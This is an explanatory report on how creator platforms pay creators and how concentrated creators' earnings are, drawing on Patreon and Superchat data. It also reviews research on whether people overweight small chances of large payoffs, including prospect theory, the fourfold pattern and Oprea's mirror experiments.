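# Overweighting of rare large payoffs and participation in creator platforms

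## What is a long shot, and how do creator platforms pay?

A creator platform is a service on which people publish their own work and may earn money from it. YouTube, TikTok and Instagram carry mostly video, Twitch carries live streams, and Patreon lets writers, musicians and video makers sell subscriptions to their followers. Starting costs little, and many people do it for money. In August 2026, YouTube counted over 3 million creators in its payment programme alone. Earnings are very uneven. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2026) found in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* that a small number of creators on Patreon earn far more than the typical creator.

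A long shot is an option with a small chance of a large payoff and a large chance of little or nothing. A lottery ticket is the clearest example, and posting on a creator platform in the hope of earning an income looks like another. Many people may do it because they misjudge small chances, either by overestimating how likely success is or by giving it more weight in their decision than its probability warrants. They may also have reasons that involve no misjudgement, such as enjoying posting or learning skills that pay elsewhere.

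### How creators earn money

The oldest method is to give creators a share of the revenue from advertisements that run with their videos. YouTube pays creators 55% of the net revenue from advertisements on the page where a longer video plays. Advertisements on Shorts, which are brief vertical videos that viewers swipe through, run between videos and are not tied to any one of them. YouTube therefore pools the money each month, uses some of it to cover music licences, and allocates the creators' part by share of views. Each creator keeps 45% of their allocation. Subscribers to YouTube Premium pay to avoid advertisements, and 30% of the net revenue from their subscriptions goes into a similar pool. For example, $10 of net subscription revenue would put $3 into the pool, and if subscribers watched only long videos, the makers of those videos would receive $1.65. The partner agreement does not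 guarantee creators any payment.

Creators must also qualify for payment. Under rules that take effect in February 2027, YouTube will admit new creators to advertising and Premium revenue only if they have 8,000 hours of viewing in a year or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days. The hours requirement is double the one YouTube set in 2018 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining creator economy*) and averages about 22 hours of viewing a day. To share in Shorts revenue, creators will need 10 million views over the previous 90 days. TikTok pays only for videos longer than a minute, and creators need 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days (TikTok, 2024, *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program*). These thresholds mean that a creator with a small audience earns no advertising money, whereas a plain percentage would bring in a little.

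Some platforms pay bonuses out of their own budgets. In 2021, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began to reward creators for views on their short videos, up to a maximum of $35,000 a month. Fortune (2023) reported that many creators could not work out how to qualify, while some reached the maximum with simple face-filter videos. Meta's newer *Creator Fast Track* (2026) is closer to a wage, giving established creators guaranteed pay and extra reach on Facebook. According to Net Influencer's *Facebook Launches Creator Fast Track Program*, the guaranteed pay lasts three months and starts at $1,000 a month for people who already have at least 100,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, so beginners cannot get it.

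Fans can also pay creators directly, through subscriptions or tips. In *Monetization for All*, Minton (2026) announced that Twitch would open both to eligible streamers worldwide from May 2026 to help newcomers. YouTube gives creators 70% of the net revenue from channel memberships and tips. Strauss and colleagues explain that Patreon offers little help in finding new creators, so most subscribers arrive through links from videos or profiles on other platforms. Direct payment makes a good living possible without a mass audience. Rijo cites a 2008 essay in which Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that a creator needs only a thousand people who each spend $100 a year to earn $100,000.

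Sponsorship is creators' largest source of income. A company pays a creator a negotiated fee to feature its product, and the platform takes no share. Rijo reports that such deals made up about 70% of creators' revenue in survey data cited by the bank Goldman Sachs, and adds that buyers still rely on follower counts when they set their rates. Many creators also earn commissions on sales or sell merchandise. Platform payouts therefore leave out much of what successful creators earn, and the gap may be largest for top creators because sponsors concentrate on them.

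### How a feed finds an audience for a post

Nearly all of this money depends on an audience, and most newcomers do not have one. They rely on the recommendation feed, the stream of posts, many from strangers, that a platform selects for each viewer. Nobody has watched a new post yet, so the platform has no record from which to predict who would like it, a difficulty engineers call the cold-start problem.

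The usual solution is a trial. According to Instagram's *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025), the platform shows a reel, or short video, to the creator's followers and to a small group of other people who seem likely to enjoy it. It then shows the best-performing reels to a slightly wider group, the best of those to a wider group still, and so on. *After One-Click Video* (2026), a paper on video platforms, gives rough, purely illustrative numbers for the process: about a hundred trial viewers, then about five hundred for a post that performs above the average of similar items, then more in each later round. Instagram gives no figure for the share of reels that pass each round.

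Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has compared the process to a staged audition. In remarks that Storyboard18 reported in December 2025, he said that TikTok was among the first to rely heavily on it and that Instagram, YouTube and Facebook now do the same. YouTube describes its system somewhat differently, telling creators that it finds videos for each viewer who visits rather than promoting videos to an audience. But in an interview covered in ETCentric's *YouTube Unravels Shorts, Demystifying Discovery Algorithm*, a YouTube product manager spoke of finding a "seed audience" for a new Short. The difference matters little for a beginner, since on either account the first viewers' response has a large effect on how many more people see the video.

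*SocRipple*, by Meta engineers Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni (2025), describes one such system. The system first sends a new video to the creator's followers and records who watches or likes it. When another user opens the feed, it finds people with similar viewing histories and collects the new videos they have engaged with in the past 24 hours. The best-supported of these become candidates for that user's feed. In a two-week trial on a large video platform, the share of distribution that went to videos less than a day old rose by 36%, while viewers engaged with new videos at the same rate as before. A beginner's chance of finding an audience therefore depends partly on the platform, which can raise or lower it by changing the software.

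Past success counts for less in such a system than it did when people watched mainly the accounts they followed. TikTok (2023) says its recommendations do not directly use follower count or earlier hits, although accounts with many followers tend to get more views. YouTube also uses fresh data for each video, but a long run of posts that fail to interest viewers can hurt a channel. This design lets an unknown person reach millions, but it also makes results erratic, and Instagram advises creators to "embrace unpredictability".

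If one post in ten passes each round of selection, only one in a thousand is left after three rounds. Posting differs from a lottery, however, because the outcome depends on the work as well as on luck. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025), a theoretical paper, models a newcomer who gets a few early exposures and reaches a larger audience only if the response is good enough. When the early exposures are too few, effort hardly affects the outcome, so newcomers who foresee this put in less effort. The platform then judges newcomers to be weak and gives the next ones even fewer early exposures. This loop is a result within a model, and how strongly it operates on any real platform is an open question.

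### The arithmetic of a long shot

Suppose that 1,000 people post for a year, and one earns $100,000 while the rest earn nothing. The mean, which is the total divided by the number of people, is $100. The median, which is the middle amount when everyone is ranked by earnings, is zero. Statisticians call this distribution skewed because a long tail on one side pulls the mean away from the typical case. It would be true to say that these creators earn $100 on average, but that figure would mislead almost anyone who used it to guess their own earnings.

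Expected value applies the same arithmetic to one person's prospects before the outcome is known. It is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. For a person with a 1-in-1,000 chance of $100,000 and otherwise nothing, the expected value is 0.001 × $100,000 + 0.999 × $0 = $100. This equals the mean above, but the mean in an actual group can differ from it. If each of 1,000 people had that chance independently, the probability that none of them won anything would be about 37%.

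The average net gain is the expected value minus the participation cost, which is the money a person spends on taking part plus the value of the time in its next best use. Suppose someone considering a year of posting would spend $100 on a microphone and a light, and 40 hours that she could otherwise sell at $10 an hour. Her participation cost would be $500. She has a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning $100,000 over the whole year, however many posts she makes, and otherwise earns nothing. The expected value is therefore $100, and she loses $400 on average. She would need a 1 in 200 chance to break even.

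Real creators face a range of outcomes between nothing and $100,000, they can stop after a bad month, and their chances differ with talent and effort. The example leaves this out, along with any pleasure in the work. It is useful because the right answer in money terms is known, which makes it easy to see the ways people depart from it.

### Overestimation and overweighting

Two people might accept this offer for different reasons. Ana believes her chance is 1 in 50. By her estimate, the year is worth $2,000 and costs $500, so she starts posting, which is the right choice given her belief. But the chance she believes she has is twenty times the true one. This is overestimation, which means thinking an event is more probable than it is.

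Ben knows that his chance of getting the $100,000 is 1 in 1,000. He can work out that the expected value is $100, but he pays the $500 anyway. If money is his only reason, he must be deciding as though the chance were at least 1 in 200, five times what he knows it to be. This is called overweighting, and it can happen even when a person's beliefs are accurate. Psychologists describe it with a probability weighting function, which converts a stated probability into the weight it gets in a choice.

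In *The Psychology of Tail Events*, a 2013 survey of the research, Barberis treats these as successive steps. A person first judges how probable a rare event is, then decides how much weight to give it. Errors at the two steps can compound, so an event with a true probability of 0.001 may seem to have a probability of 0.002 and then receive a weight greater than 0.002. For the first step, Barberis cites studies in which people overestimated the frequency of rare causes of death. For the second, he notes that people typically prefer a 0.001 chance of $5,000 to a certain $5, and also prefer paying $5 to facing a 0.001 chance of losing $5,000. People are told the odds in both choices, so misjudging them cannot explain these preferences. Standard theory has trouble explaining why people would take a risk in the first choice and pay to avoid one in the second, but both preferences make sense if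 people give extra weight to the rare, extreme outcome.

Ana should give up the plan if she sees reliable figures, but Ben would learn nothing new from them. Barberis writes that overestimation is a mistake, but that it is less clear that overweighting is one. Ben may just care a great deal about having some chance at a different life.

An observer who sees only that both of them post cannot tell them apart, or tell either from a third person who knows the odds and gets $400 worth of enjoyment out of the year. Separating them requires asking people what they believe, and Barberis remarks that good data on beliefs are hard to come by. A lottery can print its odds on the ticket, but platforms generally do not disclose what their creators earn, as Strauss and colleagues note. A person about to start posting therefore has to estimate the chance of a large payoff before they can give it any weight.

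### The claim, link by link

The claim that misjudged odds draw more people to creator platforms and lower creators' average earnings has several steps. A few people take most of the money. People considering starting misjudge their small chance of joining them, and success stories contribute to this mistake. More people therefore enter than would if they judged the odds correctly, which lowers average earnings.

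Each link needs its own evidence, because any of them could hold while the next one fails. Earnings records can show that payoffs are concentrated, but not what creators expected to earn. Laboratory choices between gambles with stated odds provide evidence about overweighting, but they don't show what people believe about YouTube. To show that success stories matter, researchers would want to compare the expectations of people who saw them with those of similar people who did not. Even if people are shown to misjudge their chances, the error might have little effect on participation if most of them would have posted anyway for fun.

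Whether newcomers lower the average payout depends on where the money comes from. If 2,000 people compete for a single $100,000 prize instead of 1,000, the mean payout falls from $100 to $50. But if the newcomers attract viewers, and those viewers attract advertisers, the total grows and the mean may hold steady. YouTube expects to pay creators more in total in 2027 than in 2026, but the average payment per creator will rise only if the total grows faster than the number of creators.

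## How are creators' earnings distributed?

Few platforms disclose creators' earnings, and official statistics do not report them because national classifications do not cover social media platforms. Patreon is an exception, and Strauss and colleagues bought its monthly earnings records for March of 2018, 2021 and 2024. Their sample has 104,719 creators, each linked to at most one social media platform, which let them compare earnings by where each creator's audience came from.

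### What creators earn on Patreon

Creators who relied on YouTube received an average of $250 a month from Patreon, but half received $47 or less, and three-quarters received $119 or less. The best-paid creator received $87,802. On Twitter (now X), the average was $373 and the median $72. The table gives monthly earnings for the three years combined, except for the last column, which gives an exponent for 2024. The lower the exponent, the more earnings are concentrated among the top earners.

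| Creator's platform | Mean | Median | Top quarter starts at | Highest | Exponent, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | $250 | $47 | $119 | $87,802 | 1.80 |
| Instagram | $226 | $59 | $142 | $60,391 | 1.84 |
| Twitch | $198 | $46 | $105 | $31,436 | 1.93 |
| Facebook | $149 | $47 | $99 | $35,261 | 1.94 |
| Patreon only | $278 | $57 | $154 | $211,321 | 2.24 |
| Twitter | $373 | $72 | $215 | $169,106 | 2.35 |

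Strauss and colleagues left out everyone who made $10 a month or less, so the median for all Patreon creators must be lower than the table suggests. The figures also cover only Patreon income. A YouTuber who gets $47 from Patreon may earn far more from advertisements and sponsors, or nothing from them. Strauss and colleagues expect those other payments to be at least as uneven, because they also depend on audience size, but no detailed public data exist to check this.

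About a third of creators hid their earnings, and those with many paying members were the most likely to do so. Leaving these creators out would have made earnings look more equal than they are, so Strauss and colleagues estimated the missing amounts from each creator's number of members, type of content and year. When they tested the method on creators whose earnings they knew, it was off by $81 on average, more than the median creator earned on any platform in the table. The estimates may still capture the broad shape of the distribution, which is what the researchers needed, but they are unreliable for individual creators. Strauss and colleagues also don't explain why their platform totals add up to 201,079 observations, nearly twice the stated number of creators.

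Earnings were most concentrated in animation and podcasts and more equal in music, comics and writing. The highest-paid musicians may not use Patreon, so incomes among all musicians may be less equal than those on the platform.

### How a power law works

The upper part, or tail, of each platform's distribution roughly follows a power law. Strauss and colleagues write it as p(x) ∝ x^(−α), where x is monthly earnings above some threshold m, p(x) is how common that level of earnings is, and α is the exponent in the table. Adding up p(x) from x upwards gives the share of the tail that earns at least x, which is (m/x)^(α−1) and so also falls as a fixed power of x.

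When α is 2, this share is m/x. One in ten people in the tail earns at least ten times the threshold, and one in a hundred earns at least a hundred times as much as the threshold. With YouTube's exponent of 1.8, the proportions are about 1 in 6 and 1 in 40. A lower exponent therefore means that a larger share of the tail earns many times the threshold, and earnings are more concentrated because those people earn so much.

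Suppose that 1,000 creators earn at least $50 a month and that α is 2. About 900 of them earn between $50 and $500, 90 earn between $500 and $5,000, nine earn between $5,000 and $50,000, and one earns more than that. Each of the first three groups receives about $115,000 in total, because each step up has a tenth as many people earning ten times as much per person. If the top creator earns $100,000, that is nearly as much as the bottom 900 earn combined.

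The mean for all 1,000 creators is then about $445. If a survey missed the top creator, the mean would be about $346, but the median would still be about $100. When the exponent is 2 or less in an ideal power law, there is always a higher-earning group that adds at least as much to the total as the group below it, so the mean has no finite value. Any real group of creators has a finite mean, but it depends heavily on a few people at the top.

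The power law describes only the tail of the distribution, which starts at different points on different platforms. On YouTube, Instagram, Twitch and Facebook, it starts between $26 and $70 a month and includes roughly 40 to 55% of the creators in the sample. That is unusually low; among ordinary incomes, the power law typically applies only above about $100,000 a year. On Twitter, the tail starts at $2,114 a month and includes only 5% of creators. Twitter's high exponent therefore describes a small group of top earners and doesn't show that its creators' earnings are more equal overall. By a cruder measure they are no more equal than YouTube's, since the mean is about five times the median on both platforms. On most platforms, the very highest earners also make less than the fitted power law predicts.

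Between 2018 and 2024 the exponents generally fell on YouTube, Instagram, Twitch and Facebook, which suggests that earnings became more concentrated. Instagram had the steepest fall, from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024, but its 2024 figure is one of the least certain in the study because two other statistical methods gave different results. The trend is also based on only three snapshots, and the creators sampled changed between them. The sample had 414 creators who relied on Instagram in 2018 and 20,876 in 2024.

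### What viewers pay livestreamers

Unlike the Patreon figures, *Who Reaps All the Superchats?* (Zhao, Diep and colleagues, 2025) includes people who earn nothing. It covers virtual YouTubers, who are livestreamers performing as animated characters. Their viewers can pay for a Superchat, a message that stays highlighted in the chat. The study adds up these payments across more than a million hours of public streams by 1,923 performers, from early 2017 to July 2023. The average was $2,667 a month and the median was $127. A quarter of the performers never received a Superchat.

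Performers' earnings became more unequal between 2018 and 2023. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one person earns everything, rose from about 0.60 to 0.75. Of the 1,923 performers, 262 were managed by Hololive or Nijisanji, two agencies that recruit, train and promote performers. Those 262 took in more than all the others combined. No independent performer was among the 100 best paid.

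These amounts are what viewers paid. YouTube keeps 30%, and agencies usually take a large share of the rest, so many performers received much less. But the totals leave out income from channel memberships, merchandise and sponsorship. Zhao and colleagues took their list of performers from a fan-run wiki, which probably misses many obscure ones, so a complete list might have an even lower median.

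For the median performer, only 5% of the viewers who wrote in the chat ever paid for a Superchat, and most Superchats cost between $1 and $10. At that rate, a performer would need about 20,000 people writing in the chat to get the thousand paying fans described in Kevin Kelly's essay, and most of them might pay far less than the $100 a year that Kelly had in mind.

In October 2021, a hacker published Twitch's own records of what it had paid streamers over about two years. The records are now five years old, and they leave out sponsorship and viewers' donations through other services. Research on Twitch that Zhao and colleagues cite found a similar concentration of income. It also found that higher earners tended to have steadier incomes, as they did among virtual YouTubers.

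### How many people earn nothing?

Most people who post don't appear in any of these earnings records. Random samples of videos include them, but they measure views, not earnings. YouTube gives every video an 11-character code. For *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) searched for random codes until they had a representative sample. According to TechSpot's *YouTube by the numbers*, they tried more than 18 trillion possible codes to find just over 10,000 videos.

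In a random sample of YouTube videos, only 13% had more than 1,000 views and about 5% had none, according to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023). Sixteen videos accounted for more than half of all the views in the sample. TechSpot reports that the median YouTube video had 41 views in mid-2024. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) report in *TubeStats and TokStats* that a video with 150 views has more than about two-thirds of the videos on the platform.

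One person can post many videos, so views per video do not measure how many people succeed. In *TUBE-CENSUS*, Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco (2026) used archived web pages to list more than 106 million YouTube channels, with an average of 46 videos each. A channel with 46 videos and 41 views on each would have fewer than 1,900 views in total. Those views would have to average more than four hours each to meet YouTube's coming requirement of 8,000 hours of viewing in a year.

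The 3 million creators in YouTube's payment programme amount to roughly 3% of the channels in the census. The true share of channels that are paid is probably lower, because the census stops at the end of 2023 and misses many channels. The share of channel owners who are paid could be higher, though, because some own several channels.

Zheng and colleagues expect that few uploaders could plausibly earn an income, but they also observe that many do not seem to want a broad audience. Zuckerman and McGrady (2026), in *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive*, criticise the assumption that unpopular videos are all failed attempts to become popular. Someone who uploads a school concert for the grandparents may be happy with 12 views. This report is most concerned with people who post in the hope of earning money, and a random sample of videos does not separate them from other uploaders.

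How well creators seem to do therefore depends on which creators a source includes. Random samples have the widest coverage. The study of virtual YouTubers includes people with no income, but only if a fan wrote a wiki page about them, and the Patreon figures cover only people who already have paying supporters. Figures from companies that sell services to creators can be narrower still. Net Influencer reports an average of 32,895 views per TikTok post in early 2026 among users of Metricool, an analytics tool. People who use such a tool are probably more committed than most, and a few very large accounts can pull the average up. A beginner who took that average as normal would expect far too many views.

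### Why a few creators earn most of the money

In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen gave a classic explanation of why small differences in talent can produce enormous differences in income. Suppose one guitar teacher is slightly better than another. In person, each can teach perhaps 20 pupils, so both find work and earn similar amounts. Once they post their lessons online, every learner can watch the better teacher, and serving one more viewer costs almost nothing. The other teacher may have hardly any audience despite being nearly as good. Rosen's theory requires that audiences prefer the better performer and that one performance can reach a very large number of people.

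Another explanation, preferential attachment, does not require any difference in talent. People or things that are already popular attract more attention because they are popular. Strauss and colleagues describe a model in which each new view or follow goes to a random creator with probability γ, and otherwise goes to creators in proportion to the attention they already have. The model produces a power law with an exponent of 1 + 1/(1 − γ). The exponent is 3 if half of all attention is random, and approaches 2 as the random share shrinks towards zero.

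The result comes from differences in when creators join. When nearly all attention follows popularity, each creator's attention grows almost in proportion to the age of the platform. A creator who joined when the platform was a tenth of its present age has therefore had roughly tenfold growth, and one who joined at a hundredth of its present age has had roughly hundredfold growth. Because creators arrive at a steady rate in the model, a tenth of them joined in the first tenth of the platform's life, so about one in ten has at least ten times the starting level of attention. This pattern is a power law with an exponent of 2.

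However, the model cannot produce an exponent below 2, and the 2024 estimates for YouTube, Instagram, Twitch and Facebook are all below it. If those estimates are right, something outside the model must add to the inequality. Strauss and colleagues suggest that bigger creators may be better at turning attention into paying supporters. For example, if attention had an exponent of 2 and a creator with ten times the attention earned about 18 times as much, earnings would have an exponent of 1.8, which matches the estimate for YouTube.

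Platforms have a commercial reason to favour what is already popular. Zuckerman and McGrady imagine 1,000 equally relevant videos, five of which have millions of views. Those five are the safer recommendation because their record suggests that they will keep viewers watching advertisements. In 2023, Zuckerman wrote in *How big is YouTube?* that YouTube tends to recommend videos with at least 10,000 views. A platform can do this and still give every new post a small trial audience, since a trial of a hundred viewers leaves a video far behind one with a million.

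Eggleston and colleagues found signs that popularity carries over from one channel to another. Many large YouTube channels grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off, but second channels by successful creators skipped the slow start. The obvious reason is that these creators already had an audience, although they may also have learned to make better videos. The levelling off does not fit the simple model, in which popular creators keep growing. It suggests that a channel eventually runs out of new people interested in its subject.

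Agencies can add to these advantages. Zhao and colleagues found that virtual YouTubers at the same agency tended to share loyal viewers, and agencies often arrange joint streams that introduce one performer's fans to another. But Hololive and Nijisanji also select performers carefully, so those they choose might have earned more than average without this help. Talent, early popularity and promotion can all lead to a few large winners, so researchers cannot infer from the shape of the earnings distribution how much of anyone's success is luck.

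### Is there a creator middle class?

Strauss and colleagues argue that concentration erodes the middle class of creators, because platforms with lower exponents also have lower median earnings. This pattern depends mostly on Twitter and on creators who use only Patreon. Among the other four platforms in 2024, the median was $42 to $44 on YouTube, Twitch and Facebook, and $53 on Instagram, even though Instagram had the second-lowest exponent. Twitter is also unusual because 58% of its creators in the 2024 sample made adult content, compared with 12% on YouTube, and their audience may be more willing to pay. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have shown that recommendation systems cause the differences.

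Concentration can also increase while more people earn a reasonable amount. Suppose ten creators each earn $1,000 a month, and then ten beginners join and earn nothing. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.5, although nobody has lost any money. Some of the growing inequality among virtual YouTubers could have arisen this way as newcomers joined.

The Patreon sample has a similar pattern. The number of creators in it who relied on YouTube rose from 2,143 in 2018 to 14,457 in 2024, while their median earnings barely changed, from $44 to $43. The number earning more than about $43 therefore rose from roughly 1,100 to 7,200, even as the exponent fell. Audiences can also have a broad middle. Pew Research Center found that 42% of the creator accounts that US adults follow on TikTok have between 50,000 and 499,999 followers, and only 10% have more than a million. But those percentages cover only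 accounts that people chose to follow, and an account with 50,000 followers may earn very little.

Earning $43 a month is far from making a living. The fitted power law gives a rough estimate of how many people earn $3,000 a month from Patreon alone. If the tail for YouTube creators starts between $26 and $70 and contains 47% of them, about 1 to 2% of YouTube creators would earn that much, or roughly 150 to 340 people in the 2024 sample. The true number may be lower because the power law overstates the extreme top of the distribution. More people would reach $3,000 if income from advertising and sponsorship were included.

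For someone deciding whether to start, the share of creators who make a living matters more than the number who do. If 50 out of 1,000 creators make a living one year, and 300 out of 10,000 do so a few years later, the number has grown sixfold but the share has fallen from 5% to 3%.

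## Do people give small chances of large prizes too much weight?

In experiments where people know the odds, they usually value a small chance of a large prize at more than its expected value. The evidence is good for chances of 5% or more, but much thinner for chances as small as Ben's. He pays $500 for what he knows is a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $100,000. Researchers disagree about the cause. People may like long shots, find them hard to value, or answer experimenters' questions carelessly.

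### Prospect theory

In standard economic theory, people weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability. In the best-known account of overweighting, *Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) proposed that people instead use a decision weight, which is generally lower than the probability except when the probability is small. They suggested that this exception may help explain the appeal of both gambling and insurance.

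Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, added formulas that turn the theory into numbers. For gains, the weight on a probability p is:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

When g is 1, the weight equals the probability. A value somewhat below 1 raises the weights on small probabilities and lowers those on large ones. The median estimate among their participants was 0.61, which gives these weights:

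| Stated chance | Weight | Weight divided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 14 |
| 1% | 0.055 | 5.5 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the shape of the probability weighting curve to diminishing sensitivity. People notice a change in probability most when it is close to impossibility or certainty, so going from no chance to a 10% chance matters more than going from 30% to 40%. People also become less sensitive to additional money as a gain grows. In their model, a gain of x dollars has a value of x^0.88, so doubling a prize multiplies its value by only about 1.84.

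Under these formulas, Ben's 1-in-1,000 chance has a weight of about 0.0145. The $100,000 prize has a value of 100,000^0.88, or about 25,100, which multiplied by the weight gives about 363. The amount of cash with the same value is 363^(1/0.88), or about $810. Someone who fits the formulas would therefore treat the chance like $810 in hand and would give up $500 for it, although its expected value is $100. The weight alone would make the chance worth about $1,445, but each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, which lowers the figure.

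The result depends on how Ben thinks about the $500. The comparison above treats it as money he could have instead. Tversky and Kahneman also found loss aversion: losses count for more than equal gains, by a factor they estimated at about 2.25. If Ben sees the year as a near-certain loss of $500 with a tiny chance of a fortune, the formulas predict that he will stay out unless the cost falls to about $326. But most of the $500 is the value of his time. If he counts only the $100 for equipment as a loss and compares the year with earning $400 elsewhere, the year is worth about $490 to him under the formulas, so he starts posting. Whether people feel unpaid hours as a loss may therefore matter as much as how they weigh the odds.

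The 1992 version of the theory can also handle a range of possible incomes, which is what creators face. An income's weight is the weight on the chance of earning at least that much, minus the weight on the chance of earning more. Suppose a beginner has a 1-in-1,000 chance of $100,000, a 9-in-1,000 chance of $10,000 and a 90-in-1,000 chance of $1,000. The weights are about 14, 4.5 and 1.5 times the probabilities. The expected value is $280, but the formulas value the prospect at about $1,310. The top prize accounts for 36% of the expected value and 65% of the value under prospect theory. On this account, people who consider posting care more about the few who get rich, and less about the larger group who earn a modest amount, than they would if they went by expected value.

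### The fourfold pattern

Tversky and Kahneman based their estimates on 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble and a list of sure amounts, and the student chose the amounts they preferred to the gamble. A second, finer list narrowed down the amount the student considered equal to the gamble. The table gives the median of these amounts for four of the gambles. In the last column, the 5% rows cover all gambles with chances of 10% or less, and the 95% rows cover all gambles with chances of 50% or more.

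| Gamble | Expected value | Median valuation | Typical attitude | Share of choices with that attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | Risk seeking | 78% |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | Risk averse | 88% |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Risk averse | 80% |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Risk seeking | 87% |

A risk-seeking person values a gamble at more than its expected value, and a risk-averse person values it at less. Tversky and Kahneman found that people tend to be risk-seeking about unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk-averse about likely gains and unlikely losses. They call this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students in their study showed all four parts of it. Someone who gives extra weight to unlikely events may therefore buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy.

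The screen displayed each gamble's expected value, so an inability to work it out does not explain why the students overvalued long shots. Their answers were noisy, though. When they valued the same gamble again in a later session, the correlation between the two answers averaged only 0.55.

The students received a flat $25, so their choices had no effect on their pay. Tversky and Kahneman therefore point to an experiment that Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata ran with master's students in Beijing, who could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at these stakes, the students on average valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. The American result was similar, with the median student valuing a gamble with an expected value of $5 at $14. Canadian participants, who played for small stakes or for nothing, also gave small chances far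 too much weight. The Beijing figure may be somewhat inflated because Kachelmeier and Shehata asked people to name a selling price, which tends to produce higher valuations than a series of choices. But because the results agree across three countries, the pattern is unlikely to be limited to American students or hypothetical payoffs.

### Chances below 1%

The $810 figure is an extrapolation, because Ben's chance is well below any tested in these experiments. The smallest chance was 5% in Beijing and 1% in the American study, and Tversky and Kahneman vouch for their formula only between 5% and 95%. They write that people may either greatly overweight chances close to zero or neglect them altogether.

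Barberis's examples give some evidence about the direction of the effect at 1 in 1,000. In them, people give up $5 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $5,000, or to avoid an equal chance of losing it. Both choices fit the formulas, which imply that the chance of winning is worth about $41 and that people would pay up to $22 to avoid the chance of losing. But the choices show only that both amounts are above $5, so they cannot confirm that people give a 1-in-1,000 chance 14 times its proper weight.

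Large prizes add to the uncertainty. In the American study, the median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10 and a 1% chance of $400 at $12. The formulas predict that doubling the prize doubles the valuation. If valuations rise this slowly with the prize, a chance of $100,000 could be worth much less to people than the formulas imply. For a more extreme gamble, a one-in-a-million chance of $100 million, the expected value is also $100, but the formulas imply a valuation of about $6,900. Few people would probably pay that much. Lottery sales provide evidence about such tiny chances outside the laboratory.

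If some people exaggerate a tiny chance while others ignore it, the average weight people give it may be a poor guide to who takes part. Suppose that 900 people in 1,000 treat a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $100,000 as zero, and the other 100 treat it as 1 in 50. The average weight is 0.002. If people valued every dollar equally, a person with that weight would value the chance at $200 and would not pay $500 to start posting. The 100 who exaggerate would each value it at $2,000, so they would pay.

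A beginner on a creator platform is betting on their own ability, not on a random draw. Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments by Chip Heath and Tversky in which people preferred betting on subjects they knew well to betting on games of chance with the same odds. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that different kinds of uncertainty may need different weighting functions. Someone who knows a lot about bicycle repair might therefore find a video channel on the subject more attractive than a lottery with the same odds.

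### Lotteries without risk

Ben may seem to have an unusual taste for risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether risk explains much of this kind of behavior. He described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. For a 10% chance of $25, ten boxes held $25 and the rest were empty. In the lottery version, participants received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, they received the average of all 100 boxes, which here is $2.50. A mirror involves no risk, so anyone who values this one at more than $2.50 is making a mistake, however much they enjoy gambling.

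In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 gambles, each as a lottery and as a mirror, and the fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. People who made larger errors in the mirrors also tended to stray further from expected value in the lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62 when Oprea counted errors in the direction that prospect theory predicts. A pure taste for risk would produce the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% of participants showed that combination.

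Oprea concludes that much of the pattern comes from complexity, meaning the difficulty of working out what an option is worth. Arithmetic does not seem to be the main obstacle, because using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. He suggests that many people make a rough guess to avoid the effort of thinking the problem through. In support of this, the pattern was stronger among people who decided quickly, gave inconsistent answers or did badly on a short reasoning test. It was weaker in lotteries and mirrors when he tested university students and multiplied the stakes by five.

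The smallest chance in these experiments was 10% and the largest prize was $25, so Oprea's results provide little direct evidence about a 1-in-1,000 chance of $100,000. But they raise the possibility that people who overvalue such a chance are making a mistake they would want to correct.

### Did participants understand the task?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025 and argued that his instructions had confused participants. Simonsohn summarised their case on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Before valuing the lotteries and mirrors, participants answered multiple-choice questions about how each would pay, and 75% made at least one error. Among the 25% who made none, the median valuation of a mirror was its expected value, as it should be, but the median valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory.

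About 21% of participants also gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more highly than a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among participants who had made no errors on the questions, the figure was 12.4%.

Careless answers can look like overweighting. Suppose everyone should value a mirror at $2.50, but a fifth of people pick a random number between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, so the group's average is $4.50, nearly twice the correct amount. For a mirror worth $22.50, the same carelessness pulls the average down to $20.50. The group seems to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, even though nobody has weighed a probability. The median is still correct in both cases because most people gave the right answer.

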